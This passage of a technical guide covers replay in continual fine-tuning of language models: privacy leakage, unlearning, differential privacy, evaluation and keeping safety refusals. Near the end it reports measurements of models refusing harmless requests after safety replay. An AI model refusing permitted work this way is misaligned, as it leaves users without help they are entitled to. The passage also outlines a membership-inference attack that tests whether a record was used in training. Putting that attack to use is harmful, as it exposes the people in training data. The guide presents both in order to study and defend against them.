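Still, a small buffer probably increases memorization. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the stronger memorization in fine-tuned models to small datasets and repeated epochs, and a 400-slot buffer involves both. There is little direct evidence, and *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) notes that earlier studies of the link between forgetting and memorization used data whose distribution stayed the same. A larger buffer repeats each record less often, but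 2,000 slots would expose five times as many people as 400.

Besides extraction, there is the risk of membership inference attacks, in which someone who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if all the data came from a cancer clinic. These attacks work poorly on pretraining data, which models see only a few times, and much better on fine-tuning data. LoRA may reduce the risk compared with full fine-tuning, but a failed attack does not prove that a model is safe. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that existing tools are too weak to audit language models because they ignore how the tokens in a sequence depend on one another. Adapting a strong attack to account for this consistently improved it without extra computation.

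### Redacting first, or unlearning later

Redaction was the simplest fix in Wen and colleagues' tests, and it stopped every leak while lowering the task score by only 0.01. Developers should redact records before they first enter training, not just before they enter the buffer, since the model leaked 21% of the time even without replay. The tests favored redaction, however, because the addresses were easy to find and irrelevant to the tasks. In a medical note or a meeting transcript, the private details may be what the model needs to learn from.

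The researchers also tried filtering the model's answers. A generic filter stopped all the full-address leaks without changing the task score, but the addresses remained in the weights, where anyone with a copy of the model could look for them.

Unlearning methods try to remove the information from the weights. Wen and colleagues applied three of them after the model trained with replay had finished all its tasks. Two reduced the leak rate, to 36.5% and 14.0%, while the third raised it to 65.2%. Even after the method that reached 14.0%, the model still revealed the complete part of an email address before or after the @ sign in 45% of cases. None of the three would give the customer in the deletion example much assurance.

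Their own method, SPARK, corrects the model after every task. On the tokens of each email address, it adds the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so training pushes hardest against the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. On all the other tokens of the current task, a KL penalty keeps the model close to a copy saved just before the correction. When the researchers instead used a copy saved before the current task, the score on that task fell from 0.88 to 0.45, because the penalty also undid the new learning. The score did not fall with the later copy.

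SPARK reduced full-address leaks to zero and scored 0.715, higher than plain replay. In a separate test on six classification tasks, the correction took only 4% of the training time. But the method requires the text it is meant to suppress, with the sensitive tokens identified exactly. Wen and colleagues do not present it as certified erasure. It is better suited to suppressing addresses that a script can find in advance than to handling a customer's request, a year later, to delete a ticket.

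### Do substitutes solve the problem?

Self-generated replay lets the developer delete the old examples, but a model that has memorized a record can reproduce it. Researchers showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could reproduce passages of its training data word for word. If the model in the running example writes its own support tickets and one contains a customer's real address, the address goes back into training without a record number, so a later deletion request would miss it. The developer should scan generated text for personal details, just as with real text.

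A KL penalty could also preserve traces of a record, because it trains the model to match the probabilities of an earlier version that was trained on that record. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a membership inference attack against on-policy distillation, a related technique in which a model learns from a teacher's probabilities on text that the model itself writes. The attacker samples text from the target model and compares its probabilities with those of reference models that were not trained on the record. If the target gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the most confident reference model gives it 0.3, that word adds log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 to the evidence of membership. The attack averages these differences over all words and samples. The paper also studies self-distillation, in which the model is its own teacher, and this is the case most similar to replay with a KL penalty.

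Replaying substitute text avoids using customers' data, but the text may contain other people's data. Public web collections include names, contact details and copyrighted pages, and a collection's licence usually does not cover the rights in each page. The terms of commercial chatbots often forbid using purchased answers to train competing models. The safest source is probably an open model's own answers to public prompts, if the model's licence allows this use.

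### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method satisfies the guarantee if, for every set S of possible results,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a ticket was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise this to at most 73% if ε is 1, and at most 99.97% if ε is 8. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients at every training step.

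Replay makes the guarantee harder to keep. Tobaben and colleagues assume that each person's data appears in only one task, so adding more tasks does not weaken the protection. Replaying a record in later tasks breaks that assumption. If the customer's ticket is used in all five tasks, each trained with ε = 1, the simplest accounting rule gives a total ε of 5. The guarantee also does not cover the buffer. Of the four earlier private methods that Tobaben and colleagues compare, three keep an unprotected buffer.

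They also found that a classifier's list of labels can leak private information, independently of its weights. If a medical classifier gains the label "Type 2" after an update, anyone can infer that the new data included such a patient. One remedy is to add some noise to the count of people with each label and release the label only if the noisy count is high enough. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, this method drops a label with fewer than 13 examples at least 99% of the time. A menu of tasks or customer names that a developer offers to users can leak information in the same way.

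Their own methods use no buffer. One trains a small private adapter for each task and picks the answer with the highest score across all the adapters. The other keeps the pretrained model frozen and stores a noisy sum of its internal features for each class. On two image benchmarks, both were more accurate than an earlier private method with a buffer, at ε = 1 and at ε = 8. The adapters did worse under strict privacy when each task had only a few examples of a class.

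Private training has done much more damage to language models trained on a sequence of tasks. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, adding DP-SGD to replay eliminated the leaks but cut the task score from 0.694 to 0.072. Even joint training with DP-SGD reached only 0.209. Classification suffered less. Llama-2-7B's score on six tasks fell from 81.5% to 63.3%. Scores on the writing tasks probably fell so far partly because each task had only 2,400 examples, too few to average out the noise. A developer with 5,000 examples per task should expect similar difficulty.

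*Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (2025) tries to reduce this drawback by adding more noise to sensitive tokens than to ordinary ones. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their writing tasks, it scored 0.623 and leaked the full address in 3% of cases, but half of an address in 52%.

### Adapters that store no examples

Several methods protect old tasks by restricting the new adapter. O-LoRA, from 2023, trains a separate adapter for each task and penalizes overlap between the new adapter's directions and those of earlier adapters. This discourages the model from reusing directions that may be useful for both old and new tasks.

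Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELLA*, penalize overlap only where earlier tasks changed the weights substantially. The method keeps a running total of all past weight changes, W_past, and adds the following to the loss:

λ × [sum over all weights of (new change × past change)²]

If the new task alone would change a weight by G, the penalty reduces the change to about G / (1 + λ × past change²). With λ at 10,000 and G at 0.01, a weight that earlier tasks moved by 0.02 changes by only 0.002, while one they moved by 0.001 changes by 0.0099. In practice an adapter cannot control each weight separately, because all the changes come from the same two thin matrices. Past change is also a running total, so if one task raises a weight by 0.02 and the next lowers it by 0.02, the total is zero and the weight has no protection.

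The table compares these methods with replay on T5-Large, with the same four-task and fifteen-task sequences as Hazard and colleagues. The third set of results comes from *JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026), which reimplemented ELLA and improved it by setting the smallest weight changes to zero.

| Reported by | Method | Stores old examples? | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
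| Das Biswas and colleagues | O-LoRA | No | 71.6 | 65.3 |
| | ELLA | No | 79.9 | 73.6 |
| | Simple replay | Yes | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| | Best replay method (Recurrent-KIF) | Yes | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Hazard and colleagues | O-LoRA | No | 75.4 | 68.8 |
| | Reservoir replay | Yes | 76.9 | 69.1 |
| | Surprise replay with slow adapter | Yes | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Dragomir and colleagues | ELLA, rewritten | No | 78.2 | 71.6 |
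| | ELLA with sparse adapters | No | 78.9 | 72.7 |

Simple replay scores 3.6 points lower in one paper than in another on a sequence of four tasks, and 4.5 points higher on a sequence of fifteen. O-LoRA's scores also differ by more than 3 points, so gaps of a few points between papers mean little. In Das Biswas and colleagues' results, ELLA is clearly best on four tasks, but the best replay method leads by about 4 points on fifteen. Later tasks have more chances to disturb old ones in the longer sequence, and a penalty on weights can't reverse forgetting that it failed to prevent.

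On Llama-3.1-8B, ELLA scored at most a point higher than simple replay on all three benchmarks, with 77.6 against 76.6 on four tasks, 74.2 against 73.5 on fifteen, and 33.3 against 33.0 on TRACE. ELLA also needs little storage. In Das Biswas and colleagues' T5 runs, its running total took up 4 megabytes, compared with 31 for O-LoRA's stored adapters.

Wang (2025), in *Optimizing Lifelong Fine-Tuning for Multiple Tasks via Dataless Distribution Replay*, keeps a summary of the old data instead. After each task i, the method merges the adapter into the model and records the layer's weights, W_i. It also stores the matrix X_i X_iᵀ, where the columns of X_i are the inputs that the layer received on the task's examples. After training on the next task, it looks for weights W that keep the layer's outputs on every task close to their original values. The solution is

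W = (sum of X_i X_iᵀ)⁻¹ × (sum of X_i X_iᵀ W_i)

The formula uses only the summary matrices, so the developer can delete the examples. For a layer with one input and one weight, the formula gives a weighted average. If the weight was 2 after the first task and 1 after the second, and the tasks' squared inputs sum to 30 and 10 respectively, the combined weight is (30 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 40 = 1.75. In a real layer, each task mostly determines the weights along the directions that its own inputs use.

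Wang tested this with rank-8 adapters on a 3-billion-parameter model, over a sequence of news classification, translation, review classification and question answering. The method's final average was 68.2, compared with 66.9 for replaying 1% of the old data and 68.7 for joint training. Merging adapters without the correction scored 59.5. In another test with a tenth of the data, replay with 32% of the old examples overtook the method by 0.15 points. Wang's result is the strongest for a method that stores no examples, although it covers only four tasks.

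Wang argues that summing over many tokens helps protect the inputs, but did not test this with an attack. A sum over 100,000 reviews probably hides any one of them, while a sum over 50 patient notes might not. Under Tobaben and colleagues' stricter definition, the matrix is still unprotected data derived from private records. The matrix makes one part of deletion easier because the developer can subtract a record's contribution from the uncompressed sum, but the record's effect on the merged weights would remain.

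### When privacy rules out replay

Papers on replay-free methods often cite privacy as a reason to avoid replay, even though their own experiments don't use private data. Das Biswas and colleagues describe replay as a potential privacy violation, but state in their ethics section that their datasets are public and raise no privacy issues. Wang gives a similar reason and also tests on public datasets. Public benchmarks are sensible for comparing methods, but these papers don't show that a developer with lawful access to old data should give up replay.

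Developers cannot freely keep and replay old data when a contract requires its deletion, a text licence expires, or the people in the data withdraw the consent on which its use depended. The same applies when one model serves several clients, because replaying one client's records could reveal them to another's users. A replay-free method removes the need to store old data in these cases, but the model can still leak it, as the O-LoRA result shows.

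Replay is easier to justify when the text is public, when redaction removes the private details but leaves the text useful for the task, or when the organization already keeps the records and may lawfully use them for training. In the running example, the developer could redact the support tickets and replay them as usual. It would be better to keep the confidential meeting transcripts out of the buffer and train a separate adapter on them, which only the client's users can access and which the developer deletes when the contract ends.

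## Checking what the model kept: old tasks, general ability and refusals

After fine-tuning with replay, the developer needs to check whether the replay worked. Training loss isn't enough, because it covers only the examples in the training mix. A model can also keep its scores on every past task and still lose something that none of those tasks test, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

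### A test procedure

For the running example, a full check has five steps.

1. Before any fine-tuning, score the original model on all five tasks, on some general tests, and on two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless.
2. After each stage, score every task learned so far on held-out examples, meaning ones that never enter training or the buffer. Five stages give 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 scores, enough to compute backward transfer.
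3. Repeat the general tests and both request sets after each stage.
4. Run the whole sequence again without replay, and train once on all five tasks together.
5. Repeat with another task order and another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

The held-out examples matter because the model sees each stored example many times, so its scores on those examples would partly measure memorization. Similarly, if the developer replays instruction-following conversations, a test of instruction following mostly measures the effect of that practice, so the general tests should also cover something the replayed data doesn't, such as coding or factual knowledge.

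Every test should be run in both modes if a model can switch written reasoning on and off. Drayson ran some of Jupiter-N's tests in both modes, including AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents on which a lower score is better. The unmodified model scored 78.6% without reasoning and 55.4% with it. Jupiter-N scored 73.4% and 53.8%, so fine-tuning had not made it more likely to carry out such tasks.

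The runs in step 4 give the replay score a scale. The share of the possible gain that replay recovered is

share recovered = (replay − no replay) / (joint training − no replay)

Sun and Gao (2024), in *Reviving Dormant Memories*, trained four models on fifteen classification tasks with all three methods. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training, over two task orders. The replay column shows the results of replaying a random sample split equally among the old tasks.

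| Model | No replay | Replay | Joint training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion weights | 51.8 | 71.8 | 76.3 | 82% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 66.5 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 86% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 69.1 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 71% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.3 | 80.8 | 83.5 | 80% |

Replay gained nearly three times as many points for Qwen as for Mistral, but most of that difference disappears in the last column because Qwen had far more to regain. Replay can also score higher than joint training. A version that gave more examples to some tasks than to others brought the smaller Llama model to 81.1, slightly above its joint training score.

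Task order can change the result far more than the seed does. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on three tasks in all six possible orders and measured how often the models then answered harmful requests. Llama-3-8B answered 5.8% of them before fine-tuning and between 19.6% and 52.1% afterward, depending on the order. Three seeds on a single order gave standard deviations of at most 2.5 points. A developer with time for only a few extra runs should vary the order before the seed.

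The no-replay and joint control runs each take nearly as much compute as the replay run. Running all of them on a smaller model from the same family is a reasonable way to save compute, although a smaller model may forget differently.

### How an average hides a lost task

Chen and colleagues published scores for every task in their TRACE experiments, and the Qwen3-8B results show why the individual scores matter. The tasks appear in training order.

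| Task | No replay | 1% replay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stance of Chinese social media posts | 46.6 | 53.5 | +6.9 |
| 2. Stance of central-bank statements | 28.8 | 70.3 | +41.5 |
| 3. Meeting summaries | 59.6 | 60.1 | +0.5 |
| 4. Python code completion | 63.5 | 65.2 | +1.7 |
| 5. School science questions | 86.1 | 93.8 | +7.7 |
| 6. Arithmetic problems, first set | 62.0 | 65.4 | +3.4 |
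| 7. Arithmetic problems, second set | 78.0 | 77.6 | −0.4 |
| 8. Simplifying German news | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 65.9 | +7.6 |

Without replay, the model almost entirely lost the second task, but its average of 58.3 could also come from small drops on every task. The second task alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain from replay. On the other seven, the average is 62.5 without replay and 65.3 with it. The overall average also mixes percentages of correct answers with measures of text similarity, so a point doesn't mean the same thing on every task. Reporting the worst single drop next to the average takes no extra effort and would have shown the loss of the second task.

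The score of 28.8 is also odd because it is below the roughly 33% that blind guessing would get on a three-choice task. The model may be answering in the wrong form or answering a different question.

### When the ability is still there

False forgetting is a drop in score without a loss of ability. The model has lost the answer format or can no longer identify which task it is facing. Ruscio and colleagues' tiny models, described earlier, showed this when they answered in the newest task's vocabulary.

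Sun and Gao called this pseudo-forgetting. In their example, a question asked whether a statement follows from a passage about a northerner taking his cloak and hat. After later training on topic classification, the model replied that the question belonged to probability theory and gave a topic number. After training on a different set of inference questions, the model still reasoned about the passage but reached the wrong conclusion.

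To test whether the knowledge had survived, they gave models that had forgotten earlier tasks the start of a written chain of reasoning, worded so as not to reveal the answer. Llama2-13B regained its earlier score with the first 10% of the reasoning. Mistral-7B needed 20% on one task and 40% on another, and Qwen2-0.5B needed 60%. The first 60% may already contain much of the work needed to reach the answer, so the evidence is weaker for the smallest model. They then replaced the reasoning with worked examples from unrelated tasks, placed before the question, which restored part of the lost performance. However, they searched for the best examples separately for each task, and a user's ordinary prompt would not include them.

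Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a cleaner test. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then trained copies of the model from different points in training for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The training questions did not contain the test answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored near zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the new task scored 96%.

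They also repaired a chat model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Ten harmful requests, each paired with a refusal that the undamaged model had written, brought its refusal rate from zero back to about 99%. These examples restored refusals, although Chen and colleagues cite the work as showing that ten examples can restore the answer *format*. The damage had also come from a very short run, so ten examples may not be enough after a 5,000-example task. TRACE provides better evidence about task scores. In its experiments, accuracy on old tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on other tasks.

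Researchers disagree about where in the model this happens, although both explanations hold that recovery takes little training. Zheng and colleagues trace the change to the bottom layers, which process the input first. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) instead describes a shallow disruption in the first few words of the answer, which can be reversed by retraining only the output layers.

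### Telling false forgetting from real loss

The easiest check is to read fifty wrong answers. If the model responds to requests for meeting summaries with support-ticket categories, it no longer recognizes which task the prompt calls for. For tasks with fixed choices, the developer can also compare the probabilities of only the valid answers and see whether the score rises sharply. A check that takes more work is to add an explicit format instruction or a few worked examples to the prompt.

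The recovery test from the biography experiment is stronger, but outside that artificial setting it needs a control. Training on half of the old support tickets can teach a model to sort the other half, so a high score might only show that the model relearned the task quickly. The control is to give the same short training to the original model, which has had no fine-tuning. If it scores just as high, the recovery is no evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept anything.

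The two diagnoses call for different kinds of replay. When the cue is gone, a small, varied set of past examples should be enough, because one example can restore a way of answering that applies to thousands of others. In the biography experiment, storing 20% of the old questions raised final accuracy on them from 11.2% to 76.9%. The stored questions can account for at most 20 points of that gain. Storing 50% raised accuracy by only another 3.7 points. Replay did not prevent the early drop in accuracy, and the model recovered the old way of answering as training went on, so a score taken a few hundred steps into a new task is a poor measure of whether replay is working.

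When the model has lost the content itself, replaying 100 tickets cannot bring back what was specific to the other 4,900. The developer then needs more distinct examples, a lower learning rate, or retraining on the full data. Sun and Gao's uneven version of replay gives more examples to the tasks whose instructions have become worst at prompting the right reasoning. It beat an equal split by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

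If no old data remains, freezing the bottom layers can help with false forgetting. It raised accuracy on the old biography questions from 11% to 44%, and freezing the bottom three layers raised the average TRACE score from 47.4 to 53.2. But the same three-layer freeze lowered the score from 62.5 to 53.8 on a sequence of factual updates, where the model had more to learn. With LoRA, the equivalent of freezing is to leave adapters off those layers.

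### Replay protects mainly what it covers

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs without replay, the models lost only about 2.3 points on earlier tasks, but the share of harmful requests they answered rose by 17 points for Mistral-7B and 28 for Llama-3-8B. A developer who checked only the earlier tasks would have concluded that little was wrong. Replay could have recovered little on those tasks, and there is no good reason to expect replayed support tickets or code completions to preserve refusals.

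Replaying examples of a behaviour does not always preserve it equally well on all prompts. When the researchers replayed safety examples using both of the losses described below, Llama's rate of harmful responses fell from 5.8% to 1.1% on their main set of harmful requests but rose slightly, from 4.1% to 4.7%, on another set. The test for each ability should therefore come from a different source than its replay examples.

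### Safety training as an earlier task

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests before releasing the models. In continual fine-tuning, this refusal training counts as a task before the developer's first one, and the developer usually has none of its data. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new data is harmless. Bianchi and colleagues, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), found that a small set of safety examples made instruction-following models much safer, while too many made them overcautious. Based on that work, later researchers adopted a working limit on safety examples of about 5% of the new data.

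Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested that amount with rank-8 LoRA. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that merely look harmful. They then trained it on a new task, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. On the safety examples, the loss penalized differences from the safety-trained model's raw word scores, much as a KL penalty does.

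| New task | Harmful requests answered, no replay | Harmful requests answered, with replay | Task score, no replay | Task score, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Python code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7 | 18.9 |

The mathematics score fell by 2.8 points, somewhat more than the "less than 2 percentage points" in the paper's summary. Alssum and colleagues also tried fewer safety examples on the mathematics task, in a harder test where a tenth of the training data was harmful. The model answered 76.7% of harmful requests without any safety examples, 3.5% with 50 (only 1% of the new data), 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250.

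A developer without safety data can have the model write it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, prompted each model to produce safety-related questions and answer them. They filtered out repetitive and off-topic questions, ran a separate safety classifier over the answers, and rewrote the unsafe ones as refusals. Rewriting these answers was more useful than deleting them. The resulting examples made up 10% of the training mix.

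Averaged over five new tasks, the share of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.6% on Llama 3, from 16.4% to 10.7% on Qwen2.5 and from 45.5% to 13.7% on Mistral. On OLMo 2, the one model whose original safety data is public, the model's own examples worked as well as the real ones (0.5% harmful answers against 0.6%). Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a point, but Mistral's fell by 9 points on a pronoun-resolution test and 4 on medical questions.

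Replaying public safety datasets had mixed results. Aegis helped three of the four models, but BeaverTails raised Llama 3's share of harmful answers from 6.3% to 31.6%, possibly because it includes unsafe answers as well as safe ones. Developers should read the answers in a safety dataset, or run a classifier over them, before replaying any of it.

Safety can also be restored afterwards. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that training a LoRA adapter only on harmful requests paired with safe responses made models much harder to misuse with little loss of general ability, whereas full fine-tuning on the same kind of data seriously damaged that ability.

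### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any measure of harmful answers. Researchers therefore also count refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In Alssum and colleagues' harder test, the model with replay refused 9% to 16% of such requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is a little unfair to replay, because a model that has lost its safety training refuses hardly anything.

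Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured this effect in more detail. They added 500 safety examples to each 5,000-example task, so that safety examples made up 9% of the mix. Of these, 350 were refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. They used rank-16 adapters and merged each one into the model. They compared training the model on the stored answers, training it to match the original model's raw word scores, and doing both. The table gives percentages after three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

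| | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Training on stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the original model | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

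Training on the stored answers made Mistral much safer than the original model, but it also made it refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in this table, which are deliberately hard. Matching the original model kept both models close to their original behavior, so Mistral still answered about half of the harmful requests. The better choice depends on whether the developer was satisfied with the original model. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with stored answers but was 4.5% with matching.

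None of this appeared in the task scores. Mistral's code completion score, for example, ended between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. A more even buffer, with 250 refusals and 250 answered harmless requests, lowered Mistral's refusals of the difficult harmless requests by 11 to 15 points but raised its harmful answers by 1 to 6 points. Automated classifiers produced all these figures, and no one checked the classifiers' errors by hand.

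Measuring a model's internal values can't replace these tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in Mistral's internal values that separates harmful from harmless requests. Matching the original model left that direction almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical), yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on stored answers changed the direction much more, to a similarity of 0.72, but the model answered 1% of harmful requests.

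For the fifth task in the running example, 250 safety examples would be a sensible start, half of them refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. If the model then refuses more harmless requests than the original did, the developer can cut the number of safety examples towards 50 or switch to matching the original model's outputs.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
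|---|---|---|
| An old task scores near zero, and the answers look like the newest task's | The model has lost the cue or answer format | State the format in the prompt; replay a small, varied set from the first step |
| An old task stays low even after brief retraining on half its data | The content is gone | Replay more distinct examples; lower the learning rate; retrain on the full data |
| The average holds steady but one early task collapses | That task gets too little replay, or conflicts with a newer one | Give it a larger quota; if it still falls, train a separate adapter |
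| Scores are high on buffer examples and low on held-out ones | The model has memorized the buffer | Enlarge the buffer or redraw it for each epoch |
| Past tasks hold but general tests fall | The replay contains no general text | Add general text or the model's own answers to public prompts, with a KL penalty |
| The new task learns slowly or stalls | Too much replay, a penalty on the new examples, or too low a rank | Lower the ratio; apply the penalty only to past examples; raise the rank |
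| The model answers harmful requests that it used to refuse | Nothing in the mix rehearses its safety training | Add safety examples equal to 1% to 5% of the new data |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Too many refusals in the mix | Replace some with answered harmless requests; match the original model's outputs |
| Results change sharply with task order | The last task does most of the damage | Test several orders; replay more during the most damaging task |
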